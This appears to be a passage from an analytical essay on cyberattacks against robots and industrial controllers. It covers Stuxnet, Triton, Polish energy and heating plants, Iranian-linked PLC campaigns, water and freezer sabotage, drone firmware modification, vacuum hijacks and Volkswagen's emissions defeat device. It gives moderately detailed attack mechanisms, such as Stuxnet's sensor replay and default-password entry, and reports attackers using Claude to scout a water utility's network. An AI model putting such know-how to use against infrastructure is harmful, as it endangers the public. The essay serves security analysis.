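Another approach is to count known flaws instead of machines. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight require touching the hardware, and the other 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

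Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79% mostly describes other products. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws (65%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own analysis and not a record of attacks.

The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Some of the other 128 may also have fixes that the maker never announced, but others clearly don't. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use, had a flaw that let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras without a password. According to a Spanish government advisory, no solution had been reported. Even when a fix is confirmed, machines remain exposed until it is installed (the patch gap).

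A database like this can't measure how many robots are exposed, because it counts a flaw in one laboratory's prototype and a flaw in a million vacuums as one record each. It also depends on what people report. When tokay0 published the Shark flaw, the flaw had no number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company had questioned whether it needed one. A database that drew only on that catalogue would have missed the flaw.

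The same problem came up when the robot-security company Alias Robotics announced an earlier Robot Vulnerability Database. Joe (2019) replied in the ROS developer forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* that the official US database held few robot flaws because people hadn't submitted them. His team had reported three that year.

The number of recorded flaws also depends on which products researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots. If the new database includes all of them, they make up 15% of its robot records. A robot with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have examined it.

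The Robotic Hacking Community built its database with help from VicOne, a Tokyo company that, according to The Robot Report, helps robot makers find security risks and protect their products. VicOne benefits if robot makers worry about security. That is no reason to doubt that the flaws exist, but the judgement about physical safety is more open to interpretation, so it would be worth having someone independent repeat it.

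## Attacks on industrial controllers, from Stuxnet to 2026

The best-known early attacks on industrial controllers, against a uranium plant in Iran and a refinery in Saudi Arabia, depended on detailed study of the control software. In most reported cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers needed little more than a controller they could reach, a default password and software that any engineer can buy. These attackers could still do serious damage, but they usually had less control over the outcome.

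### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a computer worm that a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium gas, at Natanz in Iran. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of Symantec took the worm apart in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). One part of it looked for a Siemens PLC that controlled at least 33 motor drives from two particular makers, running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. If it found one, it waited for days or weeks, then raised the drives to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes. Weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop. The centrifuges normally ran at about 1,064 hertz, and the stress in a spinning cylinder's wall rises with the square of its speed:

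```
(1410 / 1064)² ≈ 1.76
```

Running a third faster therefore put about 76% more stress on the wall.

An older part of the worm closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that this code first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. According to Langner, the speed attack didn't need a recording because it suspended the normal control program. The program then stopped updating the speed in the PLC's memory, so the operators' screens kept showing the last normal value. Stuxnet also altered the Siemens software on engineers' computers to hide the added code from engineers who read the program back from the PLC.

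The attackers had to know how Siemens PLCs worked and how this plant's drives, valves and sensors were arranged. Symantec estimated that the work took five to ten core developers about six months and required a test installation with the same kind of equipment. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges nearly identical to the target's, which would mean the attackers rehearsed on a copy of the machinery as well as the software.

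Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service around the end of 2009. Stuxnet is a plausible cause, but this type of centrifuge often broke on its own, so the number the worm destroyed is uncertain.

By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It spread partly because many computers ran the same ordinary software, including a Siemens program with the same built-in database password in every copy. But the sabotage ran only where the equipment matched that at Natanz. The attackers' knowledge of Natanz would have been almost useless against a waterworks.

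### Triton

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a Saudi refinery. A safety controller is a separate computer that shuts a process down when a reading such as pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Disabling it removes one safeguard against an accident but doesn't directly cause one.

The refinery used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, which communicate with engineers' computers through a protocol that Schneider hadn't published. The attackers worked out the protocol and wrote software, later called Triton, that used it to communicate with the controllers. The security company FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably learned the protocol from Schneider's engineering program. The attackers also exploited a flaw in the controllers' firmware to install a hidden program in memory. Someone had left the physical switch on the controllers in the position that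 allows programming.

FireEye noted that the attackers used Triton soon after reaching the safety system, so they had probably built and tested it beforehand. That would have required Triconex equipment, which is much harder to get than an ordinary PLC.

The Triton attackers had practiced, but not well enough to avoid detection. A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares the copies. In August 2017, the copies failed this check and the controllers shut the plant down, as designed. Investigators looking for the cause found the Triton malware. According to Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response, the plant had also shut down in June, but people had taken that for an equipment fault.

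Operators therefore saw an unexplained shutdown, and the refinery lost production, but nobody was hurt. The attack ended before it became clear what the attackers wanted the controllers to do. In 2022, the US Department of Justice published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

Triton is the clearest case of attackers using a private design to gain access. The mistake that exposed them also shows how much can go wrong when attackers who understand a controller in a laboratory try to change one that is running.

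### Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturer and two plants that produce heat and electricity. Security researchers have linked the attacks to Russia, though they disagree about which group was responsible. The main technical account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks.

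Each farm had a firewall that also let staff log in from outside, and none required a second proof of identity. CERT Polska says companies in this industry often use the same accounts at several sites, so one stolen password might have given the attackers access to many of them. The attackers later erased the firewalls, which destroyed the records that could have confirmed this.

Inside, they mostly used default passwords:

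| Equipment | How the attackers got in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers that link a farm to the grid operator | Default account | Loaded damaged firmware, so the controllers restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika controllers with the same job | Default account with root access | Deleted the files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default account | Deleted files the relays needed to run |
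| Moxa converters between types of network connection | Default login | Reset them and gave them unreachable addresses |
| Some of the computers that display a substation's state | Password set at installation | Ran a program that destroys data |

Where one of those display computers had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it and failed, and the computer survived.

The Hitachi firmware is the best evidence in this case that the attackers had a copy of control software. It was labelled as a version that none of the farms used, so CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere. But their only change was to put meaningless bytes at the point where the program starts. That takes much less understanding than finding and changing a pressure limit, since almost any program fails if its first instructions make no sense.

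The attackers could have tried the damaged file on a controller they had bought, though CERT Polska found no direct evidence of this. The attack was at least partly automated and worked through the devices at each site in order of network address. If it failed at one address, it didn't try the later ones in that part of the network. A thorough rehearsal would probably have revealed this weakness.

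The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but according to analyses that CERT Polska cites, even losing all 30 sites wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Security software blocked the data-destroying program at the larger of the two heat and power plants, which serves nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in that plant's network months earlier, taking screenshots and looking for industrial control systems.

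### From a wind farm into a heating plant

CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. It published the results in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

The attackers started at a wind farm, where they reached a mobile router. Its SIM card connected it to a private mobile network that the local grid operator ran for its equipment. The network let customers' devices connect to each other, and the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. The controller was not connected to the open internet, so the internet scans described earlier would have missed it. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but found that the same network arrangement is common in Poland.

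From 18 to 25 December, the attackers explored the plant's network. On Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens PLCs, probably to prepare for the attack. They seem to have studied the target itself, unnoticed, instead of practising on a copy.

On 29 December, the attackers switched Siemens PLCs to "stop" and set a password that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 a.m., staff began resetting the PLCs and loading backups of the control programs, and the plant was soon running again with no interruption for its customers. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10.

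The attackers had learned which devices mattered, but not everything about them. They tried to reach some Schneider motor drives on the wrong network port and got no response. They also didn't need to know what program a PLC runs to stop it. Unlike Stuxnet's creators, they couldn't hide what they had done, because everyone at the plant could see that the turbine had stopped.

The company had maintenance work under way that day and at first blamed a contractor's mistake. It reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks.

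### Project files taken from American controllers

In November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers began attacking PLCs from the Israeli company Unitronics. The United States says the group works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group broke into at least 75 devices, many of them in waterworks, and replaced the operators' screens with a political message. It also replaced some control programs with its own. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a US government advisory, traces the break-ins to controllers exposed to the internet with default passwords.

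A more careful campaign followed, described in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which seven US agencies published in April and expanded on 22 July. The attackers connected over the internet to PLCs from Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens, using software those companies sell to engineers. They copied project files from the PLCs to their own servers, then altered or deleted parts of the control programs. They also changed the values shown on operators' screens.

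An attacker who takes a project file may never have to decompile anything, because the maker's software displays the control program as its engineers wrote it, often with their own names for pumps and valves. In the experiments with students described earlier, removing such names made programs much harder to change.

At one victim, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the plant's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. This resembles the invented pump controller that runs as usual but stops at 12 bar instead of 8. The FBI and its partners also report that the attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning operators. The agencies don't link this to the same victim. The security company IOActive, in *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), treats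 the two findings as one incident, which goes beyond what the agencies published.

The agencies haven't said what kind of plant this was, how long the altered program ran or whether anything reached a dangerous state. They report disruption and financial loss in "a few cases". The incident shows that attackers can remove a real plant's protections while the plant still appears normal, but it provides no evidence of an accident.

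### Eighteen months of preparation

Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the servers behind this campaign, working with Siemens. They attribute it to CyberAv3ngers and found targets in Britain as well as the United States (*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, 2026).

From January 2025 to July 2026, the group built up more than 65 rented servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). It copied the same Windows installation, with ordinary engineering software, from server to server. Each month from March to June 2026, it added the tools for another family of industrial equipment to one server in Switzerland. On one day in November 2025, nine of the group's IP addresses sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spaced to avoid triggering alarms for rapid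 scanning.

The group used no malware, and Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) points out that the group's traffic could look like an authorised engineer's. An attacker whose traffic looks legitimate on the live system has less need to rehearse elsewhere.

With a stolen project file and the controller maker's software, the attackers could still have used the servers to study and edit a plant's control program for as long as they liked before loading it back. Makers also sell simulators for testing such programs. The long preparation suggests planning, but doesn't prove that the attackers rehearsed this way.

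### Rockwell's discoverable key

Rockwell's larger controllers, the Logix family, have a weakness that illustrates the argument about shared secrets. Before such a controller accepts changes, it checks that it is communicating with genuine Rockwell software, which uses a secret key to prove this. But Rockwell supplies that software to its customers with the key inside, so someone who takes the software apart can find it.

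Researchers at Claroty, Kaspersky and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea discovered the problem, which became public in February 2021. An attacker who has the key and can reach a controller can write software that passes for Rockwell's and use it to change the controller's settings or control program without logging in. The US government gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

Rockwell couldn't remove the key with an ordinary patch, because controllers already in use expect the software to have it. Replacing it would mean changing both the software and the controllers. The company instead advised customers to keep controllers off the internet, to use a newer protocol with proper authentication where the equipment supports it, and to turn the physical switch on the controller to "run", which blocks remote changes to the program.

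In their original April warning, the FBI and its partners referred owners to Rockwell's notice about this flaw. They didn't report that the attackers had extracted the key, and the attackers wouldn't have needed to extract it. The genuine Rockwell program supplies the key, so anyone who runs the program would pass the check even if obfuscation hid the key perfectly.

The key would be useful to attackers who wanted their own tools, for example to change hundreds of controllers automatically. An attacker who works on one waterworks at a time and has a copy of Rockwell's software gains little from the key.

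### Water systems in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July 2026, someone disrupted the controllers of more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, workers noticed on Monday morning, before any automatic alert arrived, that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower normally holds about two days' water, so residents didn't lose their supply.

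Other towns also switched to manual operation. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that in Plymouth the attackers got into equipment connected over mobile networks at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Officials found no contaminated water.

The incidents extended beyond Minnesota, and some had worse effects. *What happens if the water stops flowing?*, an opinion column by Beth, relays an FBI alert of 30 July about attacks in at least seven states, including some that caused flooding or a loss of water pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. By September, attacks had occurred in at least 12 states.

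Reports conflict on how the attackers got in. IBTimes UK puts the Rockwell key flaw "at the heart of the intrusion". TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, which covers an investigation by the security company Securin, reports that the attackers exploited no conventional software flaw. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos said that recent attacks had hit small utilities whose exposed controllers had default passwords, which fits Securin's account better. Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water* quotes him calling them "very low-hanging fruit". Both accounts could be partly true, since the method may have varied from town to town.

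Nobody had officially attributed the attacks at the time. US intelligence agencies reportedly thought Iran was probably responsible, partly because the attackers had demanded no ransom, but investigators also considered whether someone was imitating Iranian hackers. President Trump rejected the suspicion and blamed Minnesota's state government.

Attribution was only slightly clearer by the autumn. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) reported in early September that the government had "tentatively attributed" the attacks to Iran. A few days later, the FBI declined to comment on any Iranian link (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond to cyber attacks*). Beth wrote in November that investigators still hadn't publicly established Iran's responsibility for every incident. Unit 42's findings that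 CyberAv3ngers had prepared for attacks of this kind make the group a stronger suspect, but they don't establish who was in Braham's controllers that weekend.

### Freezers that caught fire

In the most destructive of the 2026 attacks, on the night of 11 October, attackers got into the controls of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French premises, including supermarkets. Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* (2026), relaying reports by the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, says the temperature in some units rose from −27°C to more than 50°C. The heat spoiled large amounts of food and caused at least 15 fires. On 9 November, the French government formally blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

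The French blood service also found that intruders had raised the temperature and defrosting settings on cold stores for blood products. Freezers contain heaters for defrosting, which may explain how the shops' freezers got so hot.

The attackers probably needed to know something about which settings were dangerous, but a setting that an authorised user can change is much easier to find than a limit hidden in firmware. This attack is also the best recent example of attackers causing physical damage at many sites at once. Reaching 700 premises in one night would be far easier if the premises shared a type of controller or a central service, as the Shark vacuums did.

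### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs that attack Siemens PLCs. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) covers five product families, from the old S7-200 to the S7-1500, including safety controller versions. The attackers find exposed devices through the kinds of scanning services that researchers also use. Their programs combine published information about known flaws with a free software library for communicating with Siemens PLCs, and are disguised as monitoring tools. They can read and change a controller's memory and control program.

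The agencies think the attackers are still mostly exploring and preparing. They have seen the attackers test and refine their methods against particular PLC models, which is the most direct official evidence of rehearsal in the recent cases. They don't say whether the attackers test on their own controllers or on victims' controllers, and they don't name the attackers or report any physical damage.

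According to the agencies, AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools. The experiments on compiled code make this plausible, but the agencies published no measurements. Much of the time saved would be on ordinary programming, because the free library already handles the protocol. Without it, the attackers would have to work out the protocol themselves, as Triton's developers did with Schneider's.

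AI can also help attackers find their way from an office network to the machines. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, gives an example in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃*, a Japanese news report. In January 2026, attackers who had broken into a Mexican water utility's office network used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a device connected to the water control system, with a login page that asked only for a password, and identified it as a possible way in. Attackers who find a login page still have much to do before they can control the pumps behind it.

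### Is copying the main danger?

The cases differ most in what the attackers had to find out for themselves:

| Case | What the attackers had to work out | What they could simply use |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | The layout of one plant, how its drives and valves behaved, and how to hide the changes | A shared database password, among other ways of spreading |
| Triton | A private protocol and a flaw in the firmware | A switch left in the programming position |
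| Polish wind and solar farms | Which devices to damage | Default passwords and a copy of the firmware |
| Polish heating plant | A route through a private mobile network | Default password, standard commands |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign | What a stolen project file does, if they wanted to change it precisely | Exposed PLCs and the makers' software |

These records don't support the claim that copying, in the sense of taking a product apart to discover its secrets, is now the main danger to industrial controllers. Perfectly obfuscated firmware would probably have made little difference in Poland or to the Iranian-affiliated campaign. Blocking outside access to the controllers and changing their default passwords would have stopped many of the attacks. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 44% of respondents to a 2026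 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, named devices reachable from the internet as a way into industrial networks, up from 33% the year before. The survey relies on reports from people in the industry, so some of the increase may reflect greater awareness after a year of warnings.

But the similarity between copies matters in almost every case. A default password is the same on every copy, and anyone with the manual knows it without reverse engineering. The makers' engineering software works on every controller of the right type. In terms of the earlier cost model, the attackers spent almost nothing to find something to exploit, so even small targets became worth attacking. The number of known flaws is a poor measure of this danger. TechRadar reports that only two official security notices covered Unitronics' water equipment, yet attackers compromised at least 75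 of its controllers.

Anyone with access can stop a PLC, but staff will notice and can usually load a backup. To make a plant run dangerously while it appears normal, attackers still need some understanding of that plant. Stuxnet's developers seem to have needed a replica and months of work for this, whereas the attackers in 2026 could start from a project file downloaded from the controller. The file doesn't include some important details, such as how much pressure an old pipe can actually withstand or whether there is a mechanical relief valve. That may be one reason the known damage at waterworks has been limited.

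Lee argues that differences between plants helped protect them until about 2021, because equipment and communications varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack for its target. If plants are now becoming more alike, what attackers learn at one will be useful at more of the others. Lee's company sells security for industrial systems, and he bases this claim on experience, not measurement. The comparison between Natanz and the French freezers fits his account, though two cases can't establish a trend.

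Attackers may also be choosing the easy route only because it is available, which would fit the earlier model of work-averse attackers. If owners disconnected their controllers and changed the passwords, some attackers would give up, and the better funded might return to the methods behind Triton. With AI, those methods would take less work than they did in 2017.

### What case reports leave out

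Public reports cover only attacks that someone noticed, recognised as attacks and chose to disclose. People first attributed the shutdowns at the refinery and the Polish heating plant to ordinary faults. John Boisvert, who runs a water company in New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that there have probably been more attacks "that we just don't know about". An attack would be especially hard to notice if the attacker changed a safety limit and then waited, because nothing unusual would happen until the plant needed that limit.

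Repairing controllers after an attack can destroy evidence of it. At the heating plant, resetting the Siemens PLCs got the turbine running again but erased their logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers had also damaged the controller they entered through so badly that a laboratory couldn't read any useful data from it. CERT Polska had to reconstruct the attack from its effects, using records from the mobile operator and an old router that happened to keep its log after a reset.

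Attackers' own claims are also too unreliable to fill the gaps. Before it attacked the Unitronics controllers, CyberAv3ngers falsely claimed to have broken into several important organisations in Israel. Governments withhold victims' names and the evidence behind their attributions. Outsiders can't calculate how often such attacks succeed without knowing which plants the attackers reached but failed to disrupt.

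Rehearsal is the hardest part of an attack to detect, because practising on a bought controller leaves nothing in the victim's logs. The public knows about the reported tests at Dimona only because people talked to journalists, so the lack of similar reports about the 2026 attacks is weak evidence that the attackers didn't practise.

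## Machines altered or examined after sale or capture

The attackers in Poland and Minnesota changed other people's machines, but drone crews in Ukraine, a Polish train workshop and people with diabetes have used the same skills on machines in their possession. Several of these people published what they found, so their cases are unusually good evidence of what someone who has a machine can learn about it and change.

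### Drone firmware rewritten for war

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly small Mavic drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which opposes military use and has stopped selling to both countries. DJI's firmware, designed for peacetime, limits height and distance, keeps the drone out of certain areas and broadcasts an identification signal. Russian forces used AeroScope, a DJI receiver for that signal, to find Ukrainian drone crews and shell them.

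In May 2022, Ukrainian operators found a program that switched the signal off, an officer says in C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). The program used a command that DJI had left in the firmware, so nobody had to write new firmware.

Russian programmers went further in July 2023 with a modified version called "1001". According to Tufts University, it turns off the identification signal and removes the no-fly zones and the height and distance limits. It also lets the drone fly without GPS, so an enemy can't mislead it with false position signals. According to The Record, it also allows larger batteries. The restrictions were in software, and whoever held the machine could remove them, as researchers did when they unlocked movements on a Unitree robot.

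The number of modified drones is much less certain. DroneXL (2024) reported that the developers claimed over 90,000 by August 2024, or about 7,500 a month, but that the analyst Samuel Bendett doubted the figures and nobody could check them. The developers also had an obvious reason to exaggerate. By March 2025 they claimed about 200,000. If both totals were right, the monthly rate had roughly doubled to 16,000.

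Crews install the 1001 firmware through terminals that depend on the developers' servers, which gave the modified fleet a central weak point, much as Shark's cloud service did for its vacuums. In February 2024, *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2024) claimed a successful attack on software that Russians use to modify DJI drones. In 2025 someone attacked the servers that distribute 1001. The Record couldn't establish how much damage this did. Drones that already had the firmware presumably kept flying.

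### What captured drones have revealed

An army that recovers a downed drone can photograph its parts and read their markings, and others can check the results. Ukraine's military intelligence regularly publishes such findings. In June 2025 it described the V2U, a small Russian attack drone. The drone contained a Chinese-made computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for running AI models. The agency said the V2U could search for and choose targets on its own, and that it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

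The parts show that the drone could run an image-recognition model, but not how well the model distinguishes a tank from a tractor, or whether the drone ever chose a target in combat without a person's approval. Investigators could test the model's accuracy with weights extracted from a working unit, but the agency published no such test. The agency also had an interest in making the drone sound advanced, partly because it wanted tighter export controls on these parts.

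The best-known captured machine is an RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone that Iran displayed almost intact in December 2011. The United States admitted losing one. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as though at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

The Iranian account is conceivable, since in 2012 a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to steer a small civilian helicopter drone. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, while American military receivers can use encrypted signals that are far harder to fake. Iran would have had to stop the RQ-170 from using the encrypted signals, and it has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether it did.

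Iran also said that it had decoded the drone's data, and in 2013 it broadcast video that it attributed to the drone's camera. From 2014 it showed aircraft that closely resembled the RQ-170. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Israeli officials said its design was based on the captured aircraft. This is good evidence that Iran copied the shape and built versions that fly. But an engineer can copy an aircraft's shape without reading any of its software, so the copies are little evidence of whether Iran recovered the control programs.

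### The vacuums that shouted at their owners

In May 2024, a Minnesota lawyer named Daniel Swenson heard what sounded like a broken radio signal from his Ecovacs Deebot X2, a robot vacuum with a camera. The app showed that a stranger was watching the video and steering. Swenson changed his password and restarted the machine, but it almost immediately began moving again and shouting racist abuse. The same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, and five days later one in El Paso shouted slurs at its owner, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

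Ecovacs investigated at the end of May and found no breach of its systems. In a statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities*, the company blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries email addresses and passwords leaked from other websites. Login attempts had risen to 90 times the daily average, all from one internet address, which the company blocked.

This explains how a stranger might have got into Swenson's account, but not how they reached the camera. The video and remote control also required a four-digit PIN, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). In December 2023, five months before the hijackings, Giese and braelynn presented their work on Ecovacs robots, *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, at a hacker congress. They showed that only the app checked the PIN, so the server accepted any app's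 report that the PIN was correct.

An attacker could open other people's cameras by changing only the copy of the app on their own phone, because Ecovacs had put the access check in the app.

The researchers also knew of a Bluetooth attack, but it worked only within 100 metres, so it probably doesn't explain incidents in three distant cities within a week. Leaked passwords combined with the PIN flaw are a more likely cause, but they don't by themselves account for why Swenson's new password didn't keep the intruder out. Perhaps the server let the intruder's existing session continue after the change. Nobody has published logs that would settle this, identified the attacker or counted the robots involved.

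Ecovacs was slow to accept the problem. According to PC Gamer, it had told the public that users need not "worry excessively". heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* reported that by October 2024 the company said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but that Giese considered the fix insufficient. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024), published on 17 December, acknowledged the flaw, credited the two researchers and announced a new app version with changes on the server.

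CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a later US government notice, describes an encryption key that anyone could calculate from a robot's serial number. A year after the first advisory, Ecovacs' *Security Announcement* (2025) disclosed weak permission checks on the company's servers that might have allowed outsiders to control robots. Neither notice links these flaws to the events of May 2024.

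### Trains that would not start

The Polish company Newag builds the Impuls, an electric passenger train. An independent workshop, SPS, serviced several of them for a regional railway, and afterwards they wouldn't start. According to RAILTARGET, SPS tried to tow one of the stranded trains with a working Impuls, and the working train stopped too. Another failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its Impuls trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable.

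Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but its 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one. SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security analysts, to examine the software.

The analysts reported in late 2023 that they had found deliberate locks in the trains' software. One disabled a train after it had stood idle for too many days. Another used GPS to recognise the locations of independent workshops. The trains ran again after the analysts' work, which is good evidence that they had found the real cause, but doesn't prove who put the code there.

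Newag has always denied programming its trains to punish owners who had them serviced elsewhere. It says it told the authorities about suspected unauthorised changes before the analysts went public. It also commissioned an audit from an expert at a scientific institution and says the expert did not confirm that the locks existed (*Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, wPolityce). Other experts describe the locks as deliberate. Comparing Newag's own records of its software with copies from trains at several railways would provide stronger evidence than the opinion of an expert hired by either side.

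Newag sued the analysts and the workshop, and the copyright case opened in August 2024. Woźniak reported from the proceedings in *Newag admits* that the company conceded Dragon Sector had not modified the trains' software. This concession rules out the possibility that the analysts planted the locks they reported.

By March 2026 Newag had brought two cases, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). It wants over 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and over 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The claims total about €2.7 million, and some of the defendants are individual analysts. The Polish competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. Newag has also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had spoken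 about the locks, so that it can take her to court. The reports mention no judgment in either case.

### How a car recognised its emissions test

The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars is much better understood. In 2015 the US government accused the company of using a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens a car's pollution controls in normal use, and Volkswagen admitted it. *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, explained how the device worked.

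Regulators test a car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds, so that every laboratory gets comparable results. One American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The engine computer recorded how far the car had travelled at each moment and compared this with the distance the schedule would give. In outline:

```
when the engine starts:  assume this may be a test
while driving:           if the distance so far fits no known test,
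                         switch to road settings
```

A car driven at 100 km/h for ten minutes covers nearly 17 km, whereas at the American schedule's average speed it would cover less than 6. Once the distance was outside the accepted range for every stored schedule, the software stopped treating the drive as a test. It could then, for example, recirculate less exhaust gas, which increases nitrogen oxides but reduces soot. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

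Failing to recognise a test would have exposed the cheating in a laboratory, whereas mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only made the car run cleanly for longer. In December 2014, when Californian regulators were already investigating, new versions of the software for the Passat added a steering check. Cars on rollers don't need steering, so for some schedules the software also ruled out a test if the steering wheel stayed turned by more than 20 degrees for about a second.

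Bosch had labelled this logic the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. Contag and colleagues understood it partly through confidential Bosch documentation, which car enthusiasts who alter engine software for more power had traded online. The researchers couldn't be certain that the documents were genuine, but they checked important parts against the firmware. They found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and that Volkswagen activated it through settings. They also found a simpler, timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X, which used an engine computer from the same Bosch family.

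The team then wrote a program to look for the Volkswagen logic. It analysed 924 of 963 firmware files, taking under two minutes on average, and found the logic in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test schedule was active. The 406 files aren't a count of cars or models, and the sample wasn't random. The program looked only for distance curves, so it could miss a timer like Fiat's.

Felix Domke, one of the researchers, continued the work for years. Domke and Burger reported in 2025 that he had examined the software of dozens of engine computers and that the findings went into expert reports for courts, which often agreed that the logic was a defeat device.

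### Insulin pumps with an open radio

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, but too much can kill them. Some older Medtronic insulin pumps accepted radio commands without encryption or a password, so the sender needed only the pump's serial number. In 2011 security researchers showed that someone nearby could use this flaw to make a pump deliver a dose.

Patients and their relatives also used the flaw to automate insulin delivery. They worked out the radio commands and connected the pump to a glucose sensor through a small computer. About every five minutes, the computer predicts the wearer's blood sugar and raises or lowers the flow of insulin. In OpenAPS, a project that published its design in 2015, each change expires after a limited time, so the pump returns to the patient's programmed rate if the computer fails.

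Medtronic's later pumps rejected such commands from attackers and patients alike, and some patients bought older pumps second-hand because those still accepted them. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that an attacker could change the settings of the older models and advised people to replace them. About 4,000 Americans might still have been using them. The agency knew of no one harmed by such an attack.

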